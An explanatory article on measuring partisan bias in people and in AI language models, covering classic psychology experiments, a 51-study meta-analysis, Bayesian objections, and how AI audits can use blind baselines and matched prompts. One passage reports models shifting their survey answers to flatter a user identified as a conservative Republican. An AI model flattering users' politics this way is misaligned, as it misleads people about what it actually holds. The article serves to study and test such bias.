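# Designing symmetric tests for partisan bias in AI: lessons from the dispute over whether left and right are equally biased

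## What partisan bias means in people and in models

Partisan bias is the tendency to judge otherwise identical information or requests differently depending on which political side they favour. Psychologists have documented it in people in dozens of experiments but still disagree about whether liberals and conservatives show it equally. Companies and academic researchers now run related tests on AI models to find out whether systems such as ChatGPT or Claude treat the left and the right equally. Psychologists and AI testers both need a way to distinguish unequal treatment from a fair response to unequal material.

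Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, asked 951 American visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Each party's supporters thought it described the other party much better. This suspicion now extends to AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), politicians of both parties have called for proof that the models are not biased, and an executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" systems out of government use, although it has not been clear how a company could comply.

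Impressions cannot settle the matter, because the people forming them are partisans too. A raw difference in treatment cannot settle it either. Suppose a reader gives a liberal essay eight out of ten and a conservative essay on the same topic six. The scores alone don't show whether the reader favours liberals or the liberal essay is better.

Psychologists deal with this by using a matched-information design, in which people judge two versions of an item that differ only in the side they favour, so that a gap between the ratings should come from the judge. An item that supports the judge's own side is congenial, and one that challenges it is uncongenial. Ditto and colleagues explain that the design relies on the principle of invariance from rational choice theory, which holds that a judgement should not change when only irrelevant features of its object change. They also consider only favouritism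 that people are generally unaware of, so a volunteer who knocks on doors for one party is partisan but not biased in this sense.

### Two classic experiments

The best-known example is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), in which the Stanford psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 undergraduates two fictitious research reports on whether executions deter murder. Half firmly supported capital punishment and half firmly opposed it. One report found a deterrent effect and the other found the opposite. One followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion. The students read each result, then the method and some criticisms of it, and rated how well each study was done on a scale from −8 to 8.

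Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.5 and the anti-deterrence study −1.6, a gap of 3.1 points. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, a gap of 1.8 points the other way. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found gaps of 3.24 and 2.81, so the result about ratings looks solid. The 1979 paper also claimed that reading mixed evidence drove the two camps further apart, but this is less well supported. The original experiment had no control condition. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both camps moved towards the evidence, so people can rate an unwelcome study lower and still learn from it.

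In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the Yale psychologist Geoffrey Cohen varied which party backed a policy while keeping the policy the same. Liberal and conservative students read a made-up newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. Some read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of Republicans were in favour; for the rest, the percentages were reversed. The proposal had a lavish version, which paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, and a harsh version, which paid $250. On a seven-point scale of support, liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed the policy and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives averaged 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Whether the policy was lavish or harsh had no direct effect on support in either group.

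These students had their own views about welfare. In a follow-up without party labels, liberals preferred the generous programme to the stringent one, 4.75 to 3.31. Other liberals, who read that Democrats backed the stringent programme and Republicans the generous one, preferred the stringent one, 5.00 to 3.20. The party labels reversed conservatives' preferences too. Hardly anyone recognised this influence on themselves. When asked what had shaped their opinion, participants in the first study rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 out of 7 and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25.

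Party labels may not always have such a strong influence. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, which found that people rely less on party cues when they have clear policy information, and that encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. The first finding is somewhat at odds with Cohen's study, in which students had the policy details and still followed their party.

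Neither classic experiment fully rules out explanations other than partisan bias. Someone with good grounds for believing that executions deter murder has some reason to suspect that a study finding the opposite is flawed. A voter with no time to work out what a welfare bill would cost may sensibly treat a party's endorsement as information about it. Ditto and colleagues concede that explanations based on prior beliefs are notoriously hard to rule out, but find them less plausible where the two versions match closely and where people rate the quality of the information rather than its conclusion. Lord and colleagues' experiment meets the second condition better than Cohen's, which measured support for the policy. Cohen's first study also used different quotations from politicians in the two versions, so the party label was not the only difference. He later dropped the quotations and used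 only percentages, and liberals' support for the generous policy still fell from 5.20 with no party information to 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it.

### The two-by-two table

Both experiments fit the same table layout. The rows are liberal and conservative judges, the columns are left-favouring and right-favouring items, and each cell gives an average rating. The first letter of a cell's name stands for the judge (L or C) and the second for the side the item favours (L or R). The table below shows the figures from Cohen's first study.

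| | Left-favouring item (Democrats back the policy) | Right-favouring item (Republicans back the policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal judges | LL = 5.46 | LR = 3.15 |
| Conservative judges | CL = 2.69 | CR = 5.49 |

Liberal bias, B_L, is how much liberals prefer the left-favouring item, and conservative bias, B_C, is how much conservatives prefer the right-favouring one.

B_L = LL − LR = 5.46 − 3.15 = 2.31

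B_C = CR − CL = 5.49 − 2.69 = 2.80

The sum, B_L + B_C = 5.11, measures the total partisan bias in the experiment. The difference, B_C − B_L = 0.49, shows which side was more biased. The symmetry hypothesis, that liberals and conservatives are equally biased, predicts a difference of zero. The asymmetry hypothesis, that conservatives are more biased, predicts a positive difference. A negative difference would mean that liberals are more biased, which is called a reverse asymmetry.

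An experiment can establish the sum of the two sides' biases beyond reasonable doubt and still provide very little evidence about the difference between them. Cohen's sum of 5.11 is very large for a seven-point scale. His difference of 0.49 is small and rests on about 30 conservatives. He had to loosen the selection criteria for them because the student pool contained so few, so the two groups may not have been equally committed. The death-penalty studies don't give a steadier estimate of the difference. If supporters of capital punishment stand in for conservatives and opponents for liberals, it was 1.3 points in 1979 and 0.43 in the replication. This is one reason Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments to compare the two sides.

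Some algebra shows a deeper reason for caution. Rearranging the terms gives

B_C − B_L = (LR + CR) − (LL + CL).

The difference in bias between the two groups equals the total score all judges gave the right-favouring items minus the total they gave the left-favouring items. If one version is better on its merits, that advantage cancels out when the two groups' biases are added, but it remains when one is subtracted from the other.

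### One judge and two sides

The AI systems at issue are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. They can answer questions, write essays and hold conversations. A prompt is the text that a user sends to the model. A system prompt is a set of instructions for the whole conversation, which the model receives before it starts, usually from the company that runs the service. Audits generate far more answers than people can easily read, so testers often use an AI grader to score them. The grader is another model that follows written instructions about what to penalise.

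A model has no party registration or declared side, so nobody can say in advance which partisan group it belongs to. This is a problem for researchers who rerun human experiments on models. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) compares models' answers with those of human participants. Where the original experiments reported the parties separately, the paper compares the models with Democrats, because earlier tests had found that most models lean left.

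Testers can also assign a side by telling the model to play one. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) describes two fact-checking chatbots, one configured to lean left and one to lean right. The left bot labelled true headlines correctly 88% to 91% of the time, and the right bot 80% to 86%. Assigning sides restores the comparison between left and right, but the results describe two roles rather than the model as most people use it.

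The usual AI audit therefore has a single row, and compares how one judge treats two sides. Call the model's average score on left-favouring items AL and its average on right-favouring items AR. The treatment gap is

T = AL − AR,

and a positive value means that the left gets better treatment. A common way to fill the row is with paired prompts, two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from the company that makes Claude, describes an audit with 1,350 such pairs; one of them concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. If a grader scored the helpfulness of the answers from 0 to 10, and the left-side requests averaged 8.2 and the right-side requests 7.6, the treatment gap would be +0.6.

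This is the same subtraction that gives B_L in the human table, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Human experiments have a second row of judges with the opposite loyalties, whose ratings help show how much of a gap comes from the items themselves. An audit has no second row, so the +0.6 might reflect favouritism, or the left-side requests might have been easier to fulfil. Paired prompts also match less closely than Cohen's materials did, because a case for one party's healthcare policy needs different arguments from a case for the other's.

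A model can also have an average treatment gap of zero and still be biased on individual issues, for example if it shortchanges the left on guns and the right on abortion by the same amount. Anthropic's headline figure keeps such biases from cancelling out by rating each pair for even-handedness, but a score of 95% doesn't show which side was treated worse in the remaining pairs.

### Four things called bias in a model

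Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. The term is used for at least four properties of a model, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

Unequal help comes closest to what psychologists call partisan bias. A model might write three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the opposing one, or refuse only one of two parallel requests. Some forms are harder to spot, such as language that dismisses the user's viewpoint or coverage that leaves out a legitimate perspective. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts both as bias and notes that such bias can appear even when every fact is correct.

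A placement test measures a model's position on a left-right scale by giving it survey questions and scoring its answers as one would a voter's. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, to six leading models. All six scored left of centre, between −0.42 and −1.23 on a scale from −2 to 2. *PoliticsBench* (2026) points out that calling a model left-leaning personifies it, since the label implies that the model holds the values that go with left-wing ideas. Even if one accepts the label, a model could choose the left-wing answer on every survey item and still write equally good essays for both parties. A left-right position is also different from a dislike of particular parties. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary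 Voting Records* (2026) assesses the two separately, and reports left-leaning or centrist positions together with clear negative bias towards right-conservative parties.

Unequal accuracy means more mistakes on one side's material than on the other's, and it can only be measured where there is a right answer. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measured how often older models wrongly flagged acceptable text in content moderation. Adding a Republican topic raised GPT-3.5's false alarm rate by about 1.2 percentage points, against 0.4 for a Democratic topic; for GPT-4 the increases were 0.16 points and zero. The direction of such errors can vary by topic. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), some models' labelling mistakes leaned right on elections and left on race. A gap between parties may also have causes other than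 their left-right position. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found that a GPT model was especially likely to reject false claims associated with the AfD, Germany's far-right party. But among facts the model knew well, its score for the left-wing party Die Linke was nearly as high, 52% against 57%, which suggests that distance from the centre mattered too.

The last property is a tendency to answer the same question differently depending on the user's politics, a form of what researchers call sycophancy. On 500 survey items that divide the American parties sharply, Törnberg and Schimmel found that the six models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of items. When the prompt began by identifying the asker as a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. Such a model can pass a test of unequal help, because if the wording of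 each request reveals the asker's side and the model flatters both askers equally, the treatment gap is zero. OpenAI's audit would still penalise the flattery as user escalation, in which the model adopts the prompt's slant and amplifies it.

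## The case that left and right are equally biased

Psychologists who defend the symmetry hypothesis point to decades of experiments showing that people favour themselves and their own groups. Liberal opinions offer no obvious protection against this. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2011), a post from a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about facts, describes the mechanism as identity-protective cognition, in which people dismiss information that threatens the status of a group they value or their own connection to it. The Democratic and Republican parties are both groups of this kind, so supporters of both should be vulnerable to it.

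The psychologists Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford and their colleagues have developed a more specific version, which Ditto and colleagues present as the main theoretical case for symmetry. It holds that everyone defends their core beliefs and moral commitments, but that liberals and conservatives have different ones. Either side may therefore be more biased on a given topic, depending on whose commitments are at stake, and the two should show equal bias only when researchers combine judgements across many topics.

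An earlier paper from Ditto's group shows how the choice of scenario can affect which side looks biased. In a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person, liberals were less willing to sacrifice someone with a stereotypically African American name than someone with a stereotypically White one, while conservatives made no distinction. In a scenario about civilian deaths in a military operation, conservatives were more forgiving if the forces were American than if they were Iraqi, while liberals made no distinction. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would have found bias on one side and could easily have mistaken it for a general truth about liberals or conservatives.

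The rival view, that conservatives are more biased, has a longer history. Since work on the "authoritarian personality" in 1950, researchers have linked conservatism to rigid thinking, a need for order and resistance to threatening information. They have no comparable tradition of arguing that liberals are more biased. Ditto and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to blind spots in a discipline made up overwhelmingly of liberals.

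### Pooling 51 experiments

Ditto and colleagues compared the hypotheses with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They searched three databases in 2012, 2014 and 2016 for phrases such as "biased assimilation" and "motivated reasoning". They also searched an online repository of working papers and asked researchers for unpublished results. This produced more than 1,500 articles, chapters and dissertations. The team discarded the obviously unsuitable ones, then at least two members checked each of the rest against four criteria.

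To be included, a study had to vary whether the information suited the participant's politics, measure how liberal or conservative participants were, ask them to evaluate the information itself, and use an American sample. The team excluded experiments that matched the two versions only loosely, such as a well-known study that gave people persuasive essays with different arguments for the liberal and conservative positions. The team also excluded studies that measured only people's general opinion afterwards. A person who opposes the death penalty may still oppose it after reading one good study in its favour, and that is not a sign of bias if they changed their view as much as the study warranted.

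Forty-eight articles met the criteria, but only 11 reported enough to calculate separate figures for liberals and conservatives. The team contacted the researchers behind the other 37, but for ten of those articles the data no longer existed or nobody replied. The final set had 51 studies from 38 articles, with 18,815 participants. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, a later reply to critics, Ditto et al. (2019) say that the set is stronger because so few of the original researchers had set out to compare the two sides, and researchers with no stake in the comparison had little reason to influence its result.

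The team expressed every result as a correlation, r. Here r measures how strongly people's ratings depended on whether an item suited their side. Zero means that it made no difference, and a positive value means that people rated congenial items higher. The average across all studies was .245. If half the ratings are of congenial items, the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average), is

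2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.49 / 0.97 ≈ 0.51.

The typical congenial item scored about half a standard deviation higher than the typical uncongenial one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen congenial rating will be higher than a randomly chosen uncongenial one about 64 times in 100. That bias is clear but much smaller than the classic experiments suggest. Cohen's welfare study (.696) and Lord and colleagues' death-penalty study (.643) had the two largest effects of all 51 studies.

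| | Average r | 95% confidence interval for the average | Expected range of true effects in single studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | .245 | .208 to .280 | .003 to .486 |
| Liberals | .235 | .192 to .276 | −.038 to .508 |
| Conservatives | .255 | .205 to .304 | −.059 to .569 |
| Difference (positive means conservatives are more biased) | .009 | −.020 to .038 | −.175 to .175 |

Both sides were clearly biased, and the difference between them was close to zero. In an earlier draft from 2017, Ditto and colleagues pooled 41 studies and got almost the same result, .248 for liberals and .247 for conservatives.

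These figures rule out a large average asymmetry in experiments of this kind but can't establish exact equality. The team calculated the difference between the two sides within each study before averaging, and in most of the studies it comes to roughly half the gap between their r values. In one healthcare experiment, liberals scored .106 and conservatives .449, and the calculated difference was .184. On that scale, the confidence interval includes anything from conservatives being about a third more biased than liberals on average to liberals being nearly a fifth more biased than conservatives.

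### What an average near zero hides

The last column of the table gives the prediction interval, which estimates where the true effects of individual studies, including future ones, will mostly fall. The confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average. For the difference, the prediction interval runs from −.175 to .175. Ditto and colleagues describe this as a range from liberals being "slightly more biased" to conservatives being so. But the difference figure is about half the gap between the two sides, so the gap at either end is roughly .35, which is larger than the average bias itself.

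The individual results support this. The difference between liberals and conservatives was statistically significant in ten of the 51 studies, when chance alone would produce two or three. Conservatives were more biased in seven of the ten and liberals in three. The direction varied even among experiments on gun control, where conservatives showed significantly more bias in two and liberals in a third.

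The third experiment may be weak evidence about bias. Liberals' r was .270 and conservatives' was −.248. The minus sign means that conservatives gave higher ratings to the version that went against them, so both groups preferred the left-favouring version, by similar amounts. Overall partisan bias was almost nil, at .012, yet the difference figure was −.260, among the largest in the set. The algebra of the two-by-two table predicts this pattern when one version of an item is more convincing than the other. Some of the variation between studies may therefore come from imperfectly matched items rather than from any change in who is biased.

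Ditto and colleagues tested whether five features of the studies explained the variation: how researchers varied the information, how they measured political orientation, who took part, whether the material was scientific, and the topic. None made a statistically significant difference. Changing who endorsed a policy produced about as much overall bias (.251) as changing what the information said (.236), and scientific evidence produced no less bias than other material.

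The measure of political orientation came closest to statistical significance, with a p-value of .065. The difference in bias was .136 when researchers sorted people by their attitude to the issue at hand, .017 when they used party, and −.048 when they used self-described ideology, with positive values meaning greater conservative bias. This is weak evidence, because only five studies, with 474 participants in total, sorted people by issue attitude. Four of those were about the death penalty, so nobody can separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the topic. Still, how researchers decide who counts as a conservative may change which side appears more biased.

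The topic comparison was weaker still, with three to six studies per topic. The estimates ran from −.052 for abortion to .056 for capital punishment, and the differences between them were not significant. The 2017 draft had reported that the relative bias of the two sides differed across topics, but the final version doesn't include this finding. The lack of significant differences fits poorly with Brandt and Crawford's theory, which predicts that relative bias varies by topic, although Ditto and colleagues point out that a proper test would need more data and topics chosen because each side is known to be sensitive about them.

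Journals may also have distorted the evidence by favouring striking results. The nine unpublished studies showed about half as much overall bias as the published ones (.139 against .266). The difference in bias between liberals and conservatives did not depend significantly on whether a study was published. Ditto and colleagues acknowledge that the field's mostly liberal researchers might also have failed to publish evidence of strong liberal bias, but they found no sign of this.

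### Whether people agree that it is bias

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected, among other things, that it can be rational to judge new information by what one already believes. Ditto et al. answered partly with a survey of 401 American online workers, describing one of four kinds of experimental result to each and asking whether it showed bias. Three were political: rating a study's methods higher when its results suit one's views, liking a policy more when one's own party proposes it, and judging a political ally's behaviour more leniently than an opponent's. The fourth, for comparison, was rating the same essay higher when it was attributed to a man rather than a woman.

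Among the participants, 98% saw bias in the study's methods and 95% saw it in the essay, with no difference between liberals and conservatives. The researchers also asked whether participants had felt pushed towards an answer, and after adjusting for this, the figures were still between 83% and 93%. The survey shows that people across the spectrum object to the same kind of double standard, which is useful to anyone designing a test that both sides should accept. But majority opinion can't settle whether a judgement is rational, and the survey has no bearing on whether the two sides are equally biased.

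Ditto et al. also pointed to experiments in which favoring one's own side is hard to explain as rational. In one, people judged whether an ambiguously marked ballot was a valid vote, either for their own candidate or for the opponent. In another, people judged the same dirty campaign trick by one party or the other. Both designs are clean, but the cleaner one, the ballot study, offers little evidence of bias. Its r in the meta-analysis was .041, too small to distinguish from zero with 100 participants. The campaign-trick study, with 549 participants, had a more convincing r of .194.

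In 2019, Ditto et al. wrote that asking which side is more biased holds research back, and admitted that their original article had encouraged the question. Their meta-analysis covered only how people evaluate information they are given. People can also be biased in what they seek out and what they remember, and the two sides might differ on one of these and not another. The term "conservative" also covers different kinds of views. The needs for security and certainty that researchers associate with conservatism are more consistently linked to social than to economic conservatism, and in formerly Communist countries they are stronger on the left. In *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) go further and recommend that researchers identify what predicts partisan favouritism instead of judging whether it is rational.

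### Later tests

Many studies report that conservatives have a greater need for certainty, so it would be puzzling if they were no more biased than liberals. In *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Guay and Johnston (2021) used two national survey experiments to test whether conservatives are more biased. They also tested the assumption behind that claim, that a need for certainty makes people reason in a more partisan way.

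Guay and Johnston's first experiment gave people numerical results from a study on a political issue, such as abortion, gun control, immigration or the minimum wage, and asked them to interpret the results. In one example, people had to see that 107 out of 128 is a larger share than 223 out of 298, although 223 is the larger number. People got the answer right more often when it suited their politics. The second experiment asked about the quality of evidence, including whether a study's sample was big enough, and people again judged the evidence more favorably when they liked the results. Guay and Johnston found little evidence that conservatives did this more than liberals. Conservatives did report a greater need for certainty, but this did not cause the bias.

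Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, reanalysed the same data to look for weaknesses. A difference in mathematical ability between the two sides could have made unequal biases look equal, but Democrats got 43% of a set of simple maths questions right and Republicans 44%. The results also held when the team changed the statistical controls and when it dropped people whose party and ideology didn't match. None of nine tests found that a combined index of personality traits significantly changed the size of the bias. The reanalysis makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but it adds no new participants.

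The third experiment in Jared Celniker's *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022) deals more directly with the problem of unequal items. Celniker, a co-author of the meta-analysis, had about 1,760 people read about a study of whether liberals or conservatives are more biased. Half rated the quality of its methods before they learned the result, and half afterwards. The blind ratings provide a baseline for the same methods, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that the left-favouring and right-favouring versions are equally good.

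The table below shows how much knowing the result changed the quality rating among people whose feelings about the two camps were one standard deviation above or below average.

| | Study found conservatives more biased | Study found liberals more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning participants | +0.22 | −0.81 |
| Conservative-leaning participants | −0.60 | +0.23 |

Both groups marked unwelcome studies down much more than they marked welcome ones up. The gap between their ratings of welcome and unwelcome studies was 1.03 points for liberal-leaning participants and 0.83 for conservative-leaning ones, and Celniker found no significant difference in how biased the two sides were. Liberal-leaning participants gave higher quality ratings even when they didn't know the result, so a comparison without this baseline would have mixed their general tendency to rate studies higher with partisan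 bias.

In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) later published four studies that use this method, with 4,010 participants in total. They found that what people wanted to be true and what they already believed each biased their ratings. They list whether liberals and conservatives are equally biased among the questions the method could help resolve, which suggests that they consider it open.

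Other recent results suggest that one side is more biased, but they disagree about which. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* had people judge whether news items were true, using items chosen to resemble the real supply of news. Whether an item suited their side affected liberals' belief in it more than conservatives', which suggests more bias among liberals. But the left-favouring and right-favouring items were not matched, so the left-favouring ones may simply have been more believable.

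*Partisan or Principled (2025)* reports two experiments, with 2,352 participants, on violations of democratic norms. Supporters of both parties were more tolerant of violations that benefited their own side, though not always equally, even when the stakes looked identical. According to PsyPost's *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*, Republicans' opposition fell more sharply than Democrats' when a violation helped them. They called such violations fair, though not more democratic. On mail-in voting, the two parties also seemed to have different standards from the start, which would be a difference of principle rather than partisan bias. The larger drop in Republican opposition, however, counts against full symmetry.

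Overall, later experiments on how people evaluate evidence support rough symmetry, although much of that work comes from the group that ran the meta-analysis. The asymmetries appear with other materials and other kinds of judgement, roughly as one would expect if the balance between left and right depends on what researchers ask people to judge.

### What an AI audit can borrow

An audit that covers many topics can report both the average treatment gap and how much the gap varies between topics. Suppose a tester scores a model on 50 topics using a ten-point scale, where a positive gap favors liberals, and finds an average gap of +0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.6 between topics. The confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.07 to +0.27, so the model looks balanced. But if the gaps follow a bell curve, 95% of topics will fall between about −1.1 and +1.3. Conservatives get noticeably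 worse treatment on topics near the top of that range, as do liberals on topics near the bottom.

The meta-analysis also requires stricter matching than most paired prompts achieve. Closer equivalents of its experiments would give the model the same policy under a different party's name, or the same study with the opposite result. These tests cover less of what people ask for, but a difference between the model's responses to the two versions is easier to interpret.

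An audit can give separate figures for each side by using Celniker's blind baseline. The tester asks the model to rate a study's methods with the result withheld, then asks again in two new conversations, once with a result that favours the left and once with a result that favours the right. If the ratings are 7.0, 7.2 and 6.4 respectively, the treatment gap is +0.8, of which 0.2 comes from generosity to the left and 0.6 from harshness to the right. Celniker had to compare different groups of people because nobody can forget a result after reading it, but the same model can give all three ratings if it starts each conversation with no record of the others.

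## The case that equal bias is a false equivalence

The belief that conservatives are more biased rests largely on a theory of what draws people to conservative politics. In 2003 the psychologist John Jost and three colleagues described conservatism as motivated social cognition, a set of beliefs that people hold partly to meet psychological needs. They associated it with dogmatism, low openness to new experience, and a strong need for order and closure (having a firm answer that settles the question). Ditto and colleagues cite later work that connects conservatism with sensitivity to threat, quick intuitive thinking, and a high regard for group loyalty.

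The link between these traits and partisan bias is an inference. Someone who dislikes uncertainty has a reason to settle on an answer early and to resist anything that would reopen the question, including good arguments from the other party. If conservatives dislike uncertainty more than liberals do, they should also discount unwelcome information more. Jost concluded in 2017 that the differences are domain-general, meaning they appear whatever the subject, and that they favour liberals.

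Most of the supporting research compares people's general dispositions, not how they respond to particular political information. Guay and Johnston measured both and found that the need for certainty did not cause the bias. The traits might matter earlier, when people choose what to read, but the evidence is mixed. Ditto and colleagues cite several studies in which conservatives preferred sources that shared their views more strongly than liberals did, several that found no difference, and a few in which liberals had the stronger preference. They also cite a 2017 study in which conservatives more readily believed claims about dangers, such as terrorists and sharks, than liberals did, but not claims about benefits, such as the healthiness of carrots. This suggests a bias about threats more than a general one.

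The theory also has to explain why these needs are stronger on the left in formerly Communist countries, a finding Ditto et al. stress. Governments there promoted egalitarian ideas until fairly recently, so perhaps people who want security hold on to whatever order they grew up with. In that case, we could infer little about conservatism elsewhere from an American asymmetry. And because the needs are linked more to social than to economic conservatism, the theory applies more to views on abortion than to views on tax. Ditto et al. also cite experiments in which small changes to the wording of the measures altered which side looked more dogmatic or authoritarian.

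### The prior-belief objection

Baron and Jost (2018), in *False Equivalence*, argue that the meta-analysis of 51 experiments doesn't support its conclusion of equal bias. They object to how the original researchers chose their topics, and they think it's incoherent to discuss bias without a standard of accuracy. Their most far-reaching objection is that the behaviour in these experiments isn't irrational, because it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs" (quoted in Ditto et al.).

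Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend who lives near Berkeley and says she saw a coyote. The blogger believes her. If she said she saw a polar bear, he would assume that she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating. He is right to treat the same witness differently depending on whether her report fits what he already thinks.

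Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies a person's prior odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that executions deter murder (odds of 4 to 1) and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4). Both read a study that finds deterrence. They know the study is sound and that sound studies get the right answer nine times in ten, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

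Ann: 4 × 9 = 36, or a 97% chance of deterrence

Ben: 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a 69% chance

Two people who start with different beliefs can read the same evidence, each adjust their beliefs by the right amount, and still disagree. Whether they believe the conclusion doesn't show whether they are biased, so Ditto and colleagues left out experiments that measured only that belief.

The rated quality of the study is a different matter, and here the objection is harder to dismiss. Suppose that Ann and Ben don't know whether the study is sound. Each gives it an even chance, and a flawed study is no better than a coin toss. Ann expects a sound study to find deterrence with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For Ben the figure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Once they see that the study did find deterrence, the chance that it is sound becomes

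Ann: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) = 60%

Ben: 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) = 34%

Ann now rates the study much higher than Ben does, and neither has made a mistake. An experimenter who saw only the two ratings would call the difference partisan bias.

Ditto et al. reply that Bayes' rule is a method for combining evidence with prior belief, not for judging how strong the evidence is. Readers can also judge a study by how the researchers collected and compared their data. Someone who judged evidence only by whether it fitted their existing beliefs would never have a reason to change their mind, and over time those beliefs would become more rigid without becoming more accurate.

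In the example, suppose Ann and Ben first read an account of the method detailed enough to make each of them 95% sure that the study is sound. After learning the result, Ann should be 97% sure and Ben 91%, so prior belief still makes a difference, but a small one. The objection is therefore strong when participants know little about how a study was done, but it becomes weak once they have read the details. The students in Lord and colleagues' experiment had read the studies' procedures and some criticisms of them, which left less room for guessing a study's quality from its result.

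Even if the objection succeeded completely, it would clear both liberals and conservatives of the charge of bias, since they behaved much alike in these experiments. To show that conservatives are more biased, Baron and Jost also need the claim that liberals' prior beliefs are closer to the truth.

### Judgements that resist a rational reading

In some experiments, prior belief seems to have no proper role. In the ballot study, for example, a voter may reasonably expect their candidate to win more votes, but that doesn't justify counting an ambiguous mark only when it favours that candidate.

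A 2012 experiment by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues supports the same point with a much larger effect. People watched a video of a protest and judged whether the protesters' behaviour met the legal definition of intimidation. Everyone saw the same footage, but the protesters' stated cause varied, and people found more intimidation when they opposed it. In the meta-analysis, the correlation between a cause's congeniality and people's judgements was .353 for liberals and .380 for conservatives. Ditto et al. argue that a vague belief that one's own side has better people can't justify such a specific judgement about what those people are doing in a video. The legal question was about the protesters' conduct, not their cause, which weakens the Bayesian reply that expectations legitimately help people interpret unclear footage.

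Ditto et al. also point out that psychologists use the same design to study prejudice. If people rate an essay lower when it has a woman's name on it, few would accept prior beliefs about women's essays as an excuse. Baron himself co-wrote a 1991 paper that also inferred irrationality from different judgements of equivalent information. It studied omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act.

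They concede that trusting a party's endorsement of an unfamiliar policy can be sensible, which leaves experiments like Cohen's welfare study open to a rational explanation. This is a sizeable concession because 27 of the 51 studies varied the source of the information rather than its content, though not all of those concerned unfamiliar policies. But it makes little difference to the comparison between left and right. The average difference in bias was .015 in the 24 studies that varied the content and .007 in the others, both close to zero.

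No experiment of this type can remove the problem entirely. To make people want to accept or reject something, the researcher has to change some information, and that information may itself be a reason to judge it differently. Ditto and colleagues call this a catch-22.

### A task with a right answer

Researchers can narrow the room for argument by setting a problem that has a correct solution. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults one small table of numbers each. For some people it showed the results of a trial of a new skin cream. For others it showed what happened to crime in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns and in cities that didn't. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with these figures:

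| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control and fell in the other 75. It rose in 107 of the 128 cities without gun control. Most people notice that 223 is much larger than 75, or much larger than 107, and conclude that gun control increases crime. The correct method is to compare proportions. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. They also made a second version of each table with the column headings swapped, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

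Overall, 59% of people got the answer wrong. On the skin cream tables, liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans of similar mathematical ability did about equally well. On the gun tables, people did better when the right answer suited their politics. In the team's statistical model, this advantage was 25 percentage points for people who had answered three questions correctly on a separate numeracy test, and 45 points for those who had answered seven correctly. Kahan and colleagues inferred that numerate people do the calculation only when the shortcut gives an unwelcome answer.

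In the meta-analysis, this experiment produced one of the clearer asymmetries, with a bias of .072 for liberals and .352 for conservatives. Taken alone, this result fits Jost's theory. But Kahan and colleagues unexpectedly found that, after allowing for politics and numeracy, people were 26 points more likely to get the gun problem right when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. That answer was congenial to conservatives and uncongenial to liberals, so if that table was easier, it would inflate the conservatives' bias score and shrink the liberals'.

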